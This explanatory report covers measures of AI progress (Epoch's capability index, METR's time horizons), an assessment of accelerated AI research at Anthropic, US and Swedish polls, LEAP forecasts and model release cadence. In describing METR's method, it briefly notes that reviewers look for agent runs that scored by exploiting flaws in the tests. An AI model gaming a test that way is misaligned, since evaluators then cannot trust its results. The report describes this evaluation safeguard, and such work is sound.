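# Misleading signals of AI progress: what the public sees and what capability measures show

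## How AI progress is measured and what makes an everyday signal reliable

AI progress is the growth over time in what artificial intelligence systems can do. Two research organisations publish widely cited measures of it. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take a human. Most people follow neither and judge the speed of AI progress from things they come across anyway, such as product launches, version numbers, viral clips, the chatbot on their phone, headlines and share prices. Each of these is a proxy, something easy to observe that people use in place of something harder to observe, in this case the rate at which AI improves.

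A proxy for AI progress can give a very different picture from a measurement, as happened in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August of that year, and METR found that it could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, lists 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's earlier model o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. The improvement was small for anyone expecting a leap. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, agreed that the year had brought no very large jumps, but put the doubling time of METR's measure at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Progress on this measure was perhaps 50% faster than its historical pace, even though each launch looked unremarkable on its own.

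Everyday impressions of AI reflect its *level*, which is how capable it is at a given date, while measures of progress track the *rate* at which that level is rising. A launch shows a new level. Someone who catches a chatbot making a silly mistake also learns something about what that chatbot can do today, but would need to put the same question to last year's model to learn how fast chatbots are improving. Measuring a rate requires at least two levels, their dates, and a scale on which the gap between them is meaningful. Most of the work in measuring AI progress goes into developing that scale.

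### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Each benchmark is informative for only a while. When it is new and hard, most models score close to zero. Later, the best models all score close to 100%, so their scores no longer show which is better. This is called *saturation*. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by placing many benchmarks on one scale.

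Epoch AI does this by giving every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, links them:

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(a\,(C - D)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ its slope. Capability and difficulty share a scale, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Exam designers use the same formula to compare pupils who took different exams, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives it for a companion index of mathematics tests.

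In an invented example, an easier test has a difficulty of 130 and a harder one 155, both with a slope of 0.2 per point.

| Model's capability | Expected score, easier test | Expected score, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 150 | 98.2% | 26.9% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 73.1% |

When a model's capability rises from 150 to 160, its score rises by about one and a half percentage points on the easier test and by 46 on the harder one. The harder test is useless for comparing models at the bottom of the scale, because a model at 130 and a much weaker one would both score about zero.

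Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce models' actual scores. Scores from models that have taken both an old test and a new one put the two on the same scale. If a group of models scores around 98% on the first and 27% on the second, the second must be much harder, and the fit shows by how much. When the old test saturates, the new one is already on the scale and can still distinguish between models. The index therefore outlasts any single test and has no maximum score.

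The units are arbitrary. Epoch chose them so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Old scores can shift slightly because every new result goes into the joint fit. For example, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in an earlier Epoch AI table and 153.1 in a later one. The scores also have statistical uncertainty. In the later table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7. These scores are too close to tell which of the two is more capable, but both models are clearly well ahead of GPT-5.

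### METR's time horizon

METR's *time horizon* measures AI ability in units that a layperson can picture. It is the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) explained that METR chose this measure because AI agents (models that use software tools and act over many steps) seemed to have more trouble with stringing many steps together than with any single step. Human completion time predicted quite well which tasks a model would fail.

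METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR uses well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are *verifiable*, meaning that a program can check the result automatically. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks with no reliable human time, it uses expert estimates instead. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs where the agent got its score by exploiting a flaw in the test.

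The last step is another logistic curve, this time for the chance of success against the logarithm of human time:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 H - \log_2 t)\big)$$

In this formula, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $H$ is the time horizon at 50% success, and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. Using the logarithm means assuming that doubling a task's length lowers the model's odds of success by the same factor, whether the task grows from ten minutes to twenty or from two hours to four.

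METR's curve for GPT-5, for example, crosses 50% success at 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% at 25 minutes. These two points determine the whole curve. They are about 2.45 doublings apart, so $\beta$ is about 0.57 and each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%. The curve predicts a success rate of 66% on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour task. If it also held for very short tasks, GPT-5 would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about half a minute. METR does not publish a 99% figure because measuring one properly would require many more very short tasks.

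People misread time horizons in a few predictable ways. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they get right. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, and the results for individual tasks differ widely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. An employee who already knows the code would need less time, so METR thinks its human times are probably too long.

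### Current rates

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the frontier, the most capable models released by a given date, had risen at a steady 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this training had improved by 6 points a year.

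GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126.2, and GPT-4.5, released nearly two years later, scores 137.6, a gain of 11.4 points. Neither is a reasoning model. The frontier gained 12.5 points in the ten months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That gain came through seven successive record-holders. The largest single step was 3.2 points, smaller than the uncertainty on most of the scores, so someone judging by the size of each step would have missed the overall gain.

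In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted later models left out of the fit. On three of the four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so it is unclear whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating. The date of the change is also uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which used a single line with a break in it, put the break at April 2024, before any reasoning model was out.

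Time horizons grow exponentially, so it is natural to state their growth rate as a *doubling time*. METR's original estimate was seven months, which means growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year. After METR lengthened its task suite in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new estimates, put recent growth at a factor of ten a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. The revision changed little for individual models. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of them, and most of the new figures were within the old margins of error.

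The ECI allows a rough check on the time-horizon trend. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year comes to 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. The two measures are roughly consistent, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be, because they share some weaknesses, such as their reliance on coding and mathematics.

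The level of a model's capability is harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported METR's time horizon estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model was too capable for the test to measure well, because very few of METR's tasks were that long, and for many of those METR had only a guess at the human time. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

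METR responded with a new set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some more open-ended work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the exponential trend continued, although models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. It gives the doubling time on the plot before the update as four months, close to the 3.6-month figure.

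The doubling time is known to within a few weeks, even though the horizon of a leading model might be 5 hours or 66, because many errors cancel. If every human time in METR's data were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would also be twice too long, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times put back in. A systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that would not cancel and that the reanalysis could not test for. With that reservation, the rate of AI progress on tasks of this kind is better known than the level. Everyday experience gives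 people a better sense of the level, because they regularly see what AI can do but never observe the rate.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

Epoch's trend line has been straight since late 2024, but METR has evidence that progress at one company has sped up again. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where it examined internal benchmark results, computing data and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The assessment, published on November 5, concluded that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

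The main public evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgment is "about twice", though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Taken at face value, the central figure means that Anthropic now makes roughly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

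Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes much of the basis for METR's tentative guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. METR is more confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speed-up.

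METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of improvement had doubled, while Epoch AI found that the frontier kept to a straight line. These findings can both be true, partly because METR tracked one company and Epoch tracks the best public model from any company. In late November 2025, Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 150.0 on Epoch's scale, about three points behind Gemini 3 Pro. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5. Anthropic gained 12.5 points over that period and the frontier gained 9.4, so some of Anthropic's extra speed was catching up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the speed-up fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers in its own analysis. METR offers two possible explanations for that gap, which are described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The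 figures for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR also saw models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone fit a milder account, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos was a single step up and the rate of progress was the same before and after it. The internal models make that account hard to defend, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. If other companies also have stronger models in-house, Epoch's line tracks what the public can use, and progress inside the laboratories could be faster for some time before it appears in the line.

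The best-supported figure for the public frontier is 14 points a year, and a further acceleration is likely at Anthropic and uncertain elsewhere. If that acceleration is real and AI is causing it, the pace of progress may well more than double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that human researchers are only one input to progress, alongside computing power, so doubling the pace would require speeding up the researchers about ten times. This estimate rests on a very simple economic model. In informal polls, Anthropic staff gave estimates of the speedup as high as twelve times, but METR gave those polls little weight.

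### Three tests for a proxy

Few people will ever look up an ECI score, and a proxy does not have to be as good as one to be worth something. A useful proxy for the rate of progress would have three properties, which make three questions to ask of launches, version numbers, clips and the rest:

1. **Sensitivity.** Does it move when capability moves?
2. **Steadiness.** Does it stay still when capability does not change?
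3. **Equal units.** Does one unit of it always mean the same amount of capability?

The easier test in the invented example loses its sensitivity at about 150. Anyone who relied on it would conclude that AI had stalled there, however much the models improved afterward. Insensitive signals make progress look slower than it is, and they are most misleading when the frontier is far above the range they can measure.

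An unsteady signal is less reliable, as Epoch AI found while fitting its curves. If companies release models more often, a chart with one dot per record-breaking model fills up faster, and this alone can look like faster progress. Epoch AI therefore repeated its analysis with scores interpolated daily between releases, and its conclusions held. People who judge progress by their general impression of the news have no such correction.

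Equal units are the hardest to get, and a rate is meaningless without them. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares the problem to measuring temperature. One degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer, so it makes sense to ask whether a room is warming faster than it was an hour ago. A thermometer with randomly spaced marks would still show which of two rooms was hotter, but it couldn't show whether the warming had sped up, because the reading might be rising faster only where the marks were closer together. Lewis thinks every existing measure of AI capability has this defect to some degree.

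There is evidence that equal steps on METR's time-horizon scale are not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Elsewhere on the scale, the relation is close to even. METR had already put Claude 3.7 Sonnet past the easy stretch, at around 50 minutes, in March 2025, so that stretch does not explain the fast doublings since then. Epoch intends the points on its own scale to be equal, so that going from 100 to 110 is as much of an achievement as going from 140 to 150, but this follows from the form of its model and nobody can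 check it directly.

A signal with uneven units can still rank models, which is enough for someone choosing between two chatbots. A claim that AI is speeding up or slowing down needs a signal with all three properties.

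## What surveys show about public beliefs on AI's speed and timelines

In each of several 2026 polls, about two thirds of Americans said AI was moving too fast. Respondents were judging whether the pace was desirable, not estimating how fast AI is improving. Surveys that ask when AI will reach a milestone are more informative, because a date implies a rate of progress. For the one milestone that matches a METR measurement, the public's typical date is about ten years later than the measured trend suggests. But the public has at least once expected AI to reach broader milestones much sooner than experts did.

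### Polls on the pace of AI

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (YouGov, 2026) reports the highest figure, 71%, from a poll for The Economist in early May. Three weeks later, YouGov asked 1,604 adult citizens a similar question and got 65% (YouGov, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64% from a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research center of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC.

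| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 64% | about 25% | 8% | about 3% |

YouGov's drop from 71% to 65% probably comes from how the answers were counted rather than a change in opinion. The early May figures add up to 100%, with nobody unsure. Among people who picked one of the three answers, the share choosing "too fast" was 71% in early May, 74% three weeks later and 75% in Pew's survey. The same calculation gives about 66% for AP-NORC, which found more people who wanted AI to go faster. Its question was about AI technology in the US, which may have made some people think of competition with other countries.

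People who answer "too fast" are comparing the speed of AI with the speed they would like. Someone who believes that AI is improving slowly, but that schools and courts are adapting even more slowly, would answer "too fast". Someone who has seen the Epoch Capabilities Index and welcomes the trend would answer "about right".

Democrats and Republicans also seem to differ more about whether AI's pace is welcome than about whether it surprised them. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points. The gap was only 7 points when another pollster asked whether AI was moving faster than people had *expected*, although the two polls were six months apart.

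Çelebi (2026), in *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*, wrongly credits YouGov with the finding that 51% of Americans think AI is moving faster than they expected. That finding comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 51% in YouGov's poll is the share who are pessimistic about AI's long-term effects on society. TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is…* credits Quinnipiac correctly in its text, but combines the 71% and the 51% in a summary line without naming either pollster.

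Between March 19 and 23, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults by phone whether AI development was moving faster than they expected, not as fast, or about as fast. 51% said faster, 38% said about as fast, and 8% said not as fast. Women were more likely than men to say faster, by 56% to 45%.

This comes closer to measuring beliefs about speed, but the answers depend on what people had expected, which Quinnipiac did not ask. A person who expected almost nothing from AI would find even modest progress surprising. Still, six times as many people were surprised by fast progress as by slow progress, which suggests that Americans' expectations had been too low on the whole.

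In the YouGov poll that ended on June 1, 43% said that AI currently thinks and reasons worse than humans, 21% said about the same and 17% said better. Many Americans evidently think that AI is moving too fast and that it still reasons worse than people do, which are compatible views. Neither answer shows how capable they expect AI to be in five years.

### The LEAP panel's forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts the same forecasting questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. The public group is reweighted to match the US population, but it consists largely of people who were especially active in earlier research, so its members may follow the news more closely than most people. The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters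 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results.

Two of the questions were about METR's time horizon at 80% success. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The groups nearly agreed about the next eight months, with median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. They disagreed widely about when a model would reach eight hours. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

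LEAP also repeated a question from its first wave, held in summer 2025, about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Respondents assigned probabilities to the levels of statistician Nate Silver's scale, where credit cards are level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. Over nine months, the mean rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public.

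Individual forecasts were fairly stable, which the averages don't show. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The clearest shift was in the level each person thought most likely. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" (38%) to "technology of the century" (43%). Among experts, the share choosing "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

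The public had plenty of new evidence of AI progress in those nine months. METR's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, according to tdo, and had grown to three and a half times that length by the time LEAP asked again. This does not prove that the public should have changed its views more, because a person can accept that AI is improving quickly and still expect slow adoption, strict regulation or small benefits by 2040.

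LEAP defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a 90th-percentile professional, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century, so the experts' overall odds reach 50% later than 2050.

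The public is also more pessimistic about AI's effects. Among the public, 42% expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. While 72.7% of experts think AI will make people better at solving problems, 48.6% of the public do. For making difficult decisions, the figures are 58.3% of experts and 36.9% of the public. About two thirds of both the public and experts expect people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships, as do half of superforecasters.

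Most of the public says AI is moving too fast, yet the public also forecasts the slowest progress and expects the smallest impact. These answers make sense together if "too fast" is a complaint about a technology from which many people expect little good, rather than an estimate of its speed.

### What a date of 2037 implies

Going from 1.5 hours to 8 hours takes

$$\log_2\frac{8}{1.5} \approx 2.4 \text{ doublings.}$$

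The public's median estimate of mid-2037 is 11.2 years after April 2026, which implies one doubling every 4.6 years. Even at METR's slowest estimate of the trend, seven months per doubling, a model would reach a time horizon of eight hours in September 2027.

The groups' own forecasts for the end of 2026 provide a more lenient comparison because they don't use METR's past trend. The last two columns of this table project from 1.5 hours in April through each group's median forecast for the end of December, assuming either straight-line growth or steady doubling.

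| Group | Median date for 8 hours | Doubling time this implies | 8 hours on a straight line | 8 hours with steady doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 2037 | 4.6 years | spring 2029 | end of 2027 |
| Experts | 2030 | 1.7 years | September 2028 | September 2027 |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 11 months | July 2028 | September 2027 |

Under the public's forecast for December, the horizon would grow by 1.5 hours in eight months. If it kept growing at that pace, without compounding, it would pass eight hours in spring 2029. For it to reach eight hours in 2037 instead, growth would have to slow to less than half an hour a year from January 2027, about a quarter of the pace the public expected for the rest of 2026.

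Experts also expected progress to be a year or two slower than a straight line through their own short-term forecast would imply. Superforecasters' expectations fell almost exactly on the line through their own short-term forecast. All three groups expected progress to be much slower than steady doubling, and the public differs from the experts mainly in how much slower.

Medians of separate questions can be inconsistent with each other, because the person in the middle on one question may be far from the middle on the other. At least half of the public group said 3 hours or more for December, and at least half said 2037 or later for eight hours. Unless both shares were exactly half, some people must have given both answers, though perhaps only a few. The rest could belong to two camps, one expecting fast progress throughout and the other expecting almost none. The median of 2037 would then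 fall between the two camps' forecasts, and hardly anyone would actually expect that date.

### The eight-hour forecast against METR's measurements

METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, three days before the survey closed. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's median for the end of December and was close to the other two medians.

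From there, eight hours was 1.4 doublings away. A model would reach it in October 2026 if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, or in late February 2027 if it doubled every seven. The 80% horizon had lately been growing at about the faster of these rates or faster still. It doubled 2.9 times in the nine months between GPT-5 (25 minutes, August 2025) and Mythos (May 2026), or roughly once every three months, though METR enlarged its task set in between.

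Evidence from later in the year is less direct. Citing the METR update by Kinniment and colleagues, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is about five and a half times shorter, as it was for GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is a little over seven hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) gives a much higher figure of 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1, reconstructed from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

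Neither figure is a METR measurement at 80%, and the two differ almost fourfold. The human times behind the new METR figure are mostly estimates. Even so, at the recent pace of growth, the lower figure would reach eight hours within a few weeks. The 2037 forecast is almost certainly about ten years too late for the milestone as LEAP worded it, and the experts' forecast of 2030 is probably too late as well.

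"Eight-hour tasks" sounds like a day's work, so people may have pictured an AI system that could replace someone at an ordinary job. METR warns against this reading. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that a program cannot score. Naam cites the 26.7-hour figure to criticize it, and estimates that the 80% horizon on real work inside Google and OpenAI is only minutes long. Respondents who were thinking of real jobs had better grounds for a late date, but they were not answering the question the survey asked.

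People who follow METR's chart closely have made similar but smaller errors. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. The best model's horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 by the end of the year. By early March, when Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Others have expected progress to be faster than it was. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, included a fast-growth curve on which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of that year, as a commenter under tdo's post pointed out. The actual 80% horizon was still only 1.5 hours the following April.

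### Exponential growth bias

An obvious possible explanation for the public's late date is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how far a quantity will go when it grows by a constant factor. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people a short series of values, such as a pollution index for successive years, and asked them to extend it by intuition. It was not unusual for two thirds of the subjects to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. The errors were larger when growth was faster, and explaining exponential growth to the subjects did not improve their answers.

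Wagenaar and Timmers found in *Extrapolation of Exponential Time Series Is Not Enhanced by Having More Data Points* (1978) that more data did not improve people's estimates either. Economists later applied the idea to personal finance, where the same mistake leads people to underestimate both the returns on savings and the cost of debt. Stango and Zinman found in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009) that households with a stronger bias tended to borrow more and save less.

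The bias fits part of the LEAP results. A person who underestimates compounding will be only slightly wrong about the next few months, when growth has little time to compound, but very wrong about the more distant future. In LEAP, the public nearly agreed with the experts about December 2026, but its forecast date for reaching eight hours was seven years later than theirs.

Ignoring compounding does not easily explain the size of the error. Someone who ignored it completely would extend the past trend in a straight line. The 80% horizon rose by 65 minutes between August 2025 and April 2026, and a straight line at that pace reaches eight hours in mid-2030. A straight line through the public's December forecast reaches eight hours in 2029. With a seven-month doubling time, the correct answer is 2027, so ignoring compounding completely would account for two or three years of the delay, and the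 other seven or eight must have another cause.

Several explanations are plausible, though LEAP's medians don't show which are right. Some people may expect AI to hit a limit soon, and some may have been thinking of real jobs. Others may have had no firm view and picked a date that felt comfortably distant, and 2037 is about a decade away. People who think today's AI reasons worse than humans may also find it hard to imagine AI doing a full day's task.

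### Older surveys with very different answers

A Swedish survey shows how much a single median can leave out. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports answers from 1,026 people, out of a random sample of 4,046, collected between June and October 2024. Respondents first said whether AI would lead to a given development, and those who said it would then chose the period in which they expected it. The figures in the table are sums of the published percentages.

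| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 25% | 17% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 28% | 13% | 59% |
| AI performing all jobs as well as humans | 13% | 15% | 72% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 10% | 25% | 66% |

A large group of the Swedish public said AI would never do all jobs as well as humans, while a small group expected this fairly soon. Nearly half of those who gave a date put it within ten years. The median of all the answers would be "never", even though an average of the dates alone would suggest that Swedes expect it soon. If LEAP's public group has a similar split, its median of 2037 depends heavily on how many people think AI will never do long tasks reliably.

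The answers are also only loosely consistent. More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected AI to match humans at every job (28%). Both can be true, since a machine could outthink everyone and still be worse than people at some manual jobs, but it seems unlikely that many respondents reasoned this way. Fors Connolly and colleagues say it is unclear how informed the public's guesses are.

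Wording may have made the Swedish respondents more skeptical. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Fors Connolly and colleagues use for comparison, framed full automation in two ways. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every *task* by 2047, and that every *occupation* would be fully automatable by 2116, 69 years later. The Swedish question was about jobs, the framing that produced the later date.

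In 2018, the American public seemed to expect advanced AI soon. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe also fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The averaged probability reached 50% in 2026, compared with 2061 for AI researchers surveyed in 2016.

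The researchers were given a stricter definition, which required machines to be better than all humans. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained the 35-year gap. In a 2017 pilot study, they had asked a different sample about AI as capable as an average person, and the predicted dates were again earlier than the experts' forecasts. Toby Walsh found the same pattern among readers of a news article about AI. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2039, compared with 2061 for experts.

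The American public's forecasts were decades earlier than experts' in 2018 and seven years later in 2026. The surveys differ too much to show that people have become more skeptical about AI. LEAP respondents gave a date for a narrow software milestone, whereas respondents to the 2018 survey gave the probability of a much broader one. People who have no idea often answer a probability question with a number near 50%, which counts as an early forecast when the milestone is very difficult. The public's median for 2028 was 54%, and the median among respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering was exactly 50%.

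Judging by these surveys, the dates people give for AI milestones depend heavily on the question, so the public has no settled timeline that is simply too early or too late. Their date for eight-hour tasks is too late by METR's measure, but that error does not show that people underestimate AI in general.

### What people base their beliefs on

None of these surveys asked people which signals they used to judge the speed of AI, or showed different signals to different groups and compared their forecasts. It is reasonable to infer that launches, version numbers, clips or headlines shape what people believe about AI's speed, since people must get their impressions from somewhere, but these surveys cannot show how much each signal matters.

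Half of the adults in Pew's survey never use a chatbot, and only 24% use one daily. Yet 84% judged the pace of AI, so many of them must have relied on something other than their own experience with chatbots. They may have drawn on the AI summaries above search results, which 60% of adults read, or on news and conversation.

Age differences also hint that personal use is not the main influence on how fast AI seems to be moving. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, so if use had a strong effect, young and old should differ in how much AI's pace had surprised them. But in Quinnipiac's poll, 54% of both Gen Z and baby boomers said that AI was moving faster than they expected. Only the oldest group, born before 1946, was clearly lower, at 42%. The comparison is weak because age groups also differ in their news habits and in what they expected beforehand.

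In Sweden, people who rated their knowledge of AI highly gave much the same dates as everyone else, except that they put uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later. Fors Connolly and colleagues had expected knowledge to affect people's dates more than their views on whether something would happen at all. The result does not support the idea that well-informed people share a different timeline, though self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of how closely someone follows AI.

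Two Quinnipiac polls taken a year apart are the best evidence that people can miss AI progress when they judge it by its effect on their daily lives. In March 2026, 21% of Americans said AI affected their daily lives a lot and 29% said it had some effect, and these shares were largely unchanged from April 2025. Over the same period, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and METR's 80% horizon grew from about 20 minutes to 1.5 hours. Expectations about jobs did change, with the share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rising from 56% to 70%. Most employed people were not worried about their own jobs, so this change probably came more from what people heard about AI than from what happened to them.

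Researchers could run an experiment to test how far different signals of AI progress move people's forecasts. They could randomly assign people to see a list of recent model launches, a clip of a chatbot failing at a simple question, METR's chart, or nothing, and then ask everyone when a model will complete eight-hour tasks. They could then compare each group's dates with those of the group that saw nothing.

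## How often new models are released

Launches are the part of AI progress that the public sees most directly. Epoch AI's table of scores lists 58 models released between January 1 and August 13, 2026, about one every four days. The *release cadence*, meaning how often new models come out, is an unreliable guide to the pace of progress because it depends on commercial and safety decisions as well as on capability, and it doesn't measure how much better each model is than the one before. People may therefore be wrong when they take frequent launches as a sign of fast progress or a lull as a sign of a slowdown.

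### What decides a release date

A company cannot release a model until training has finished, so the release date depends first on when training starts. Anthropic planned to begin pretraining its next model in November 2026. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text.) On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks, until January. The main reasons, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. A commenter under that post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, a possibility outsiders cannot check.

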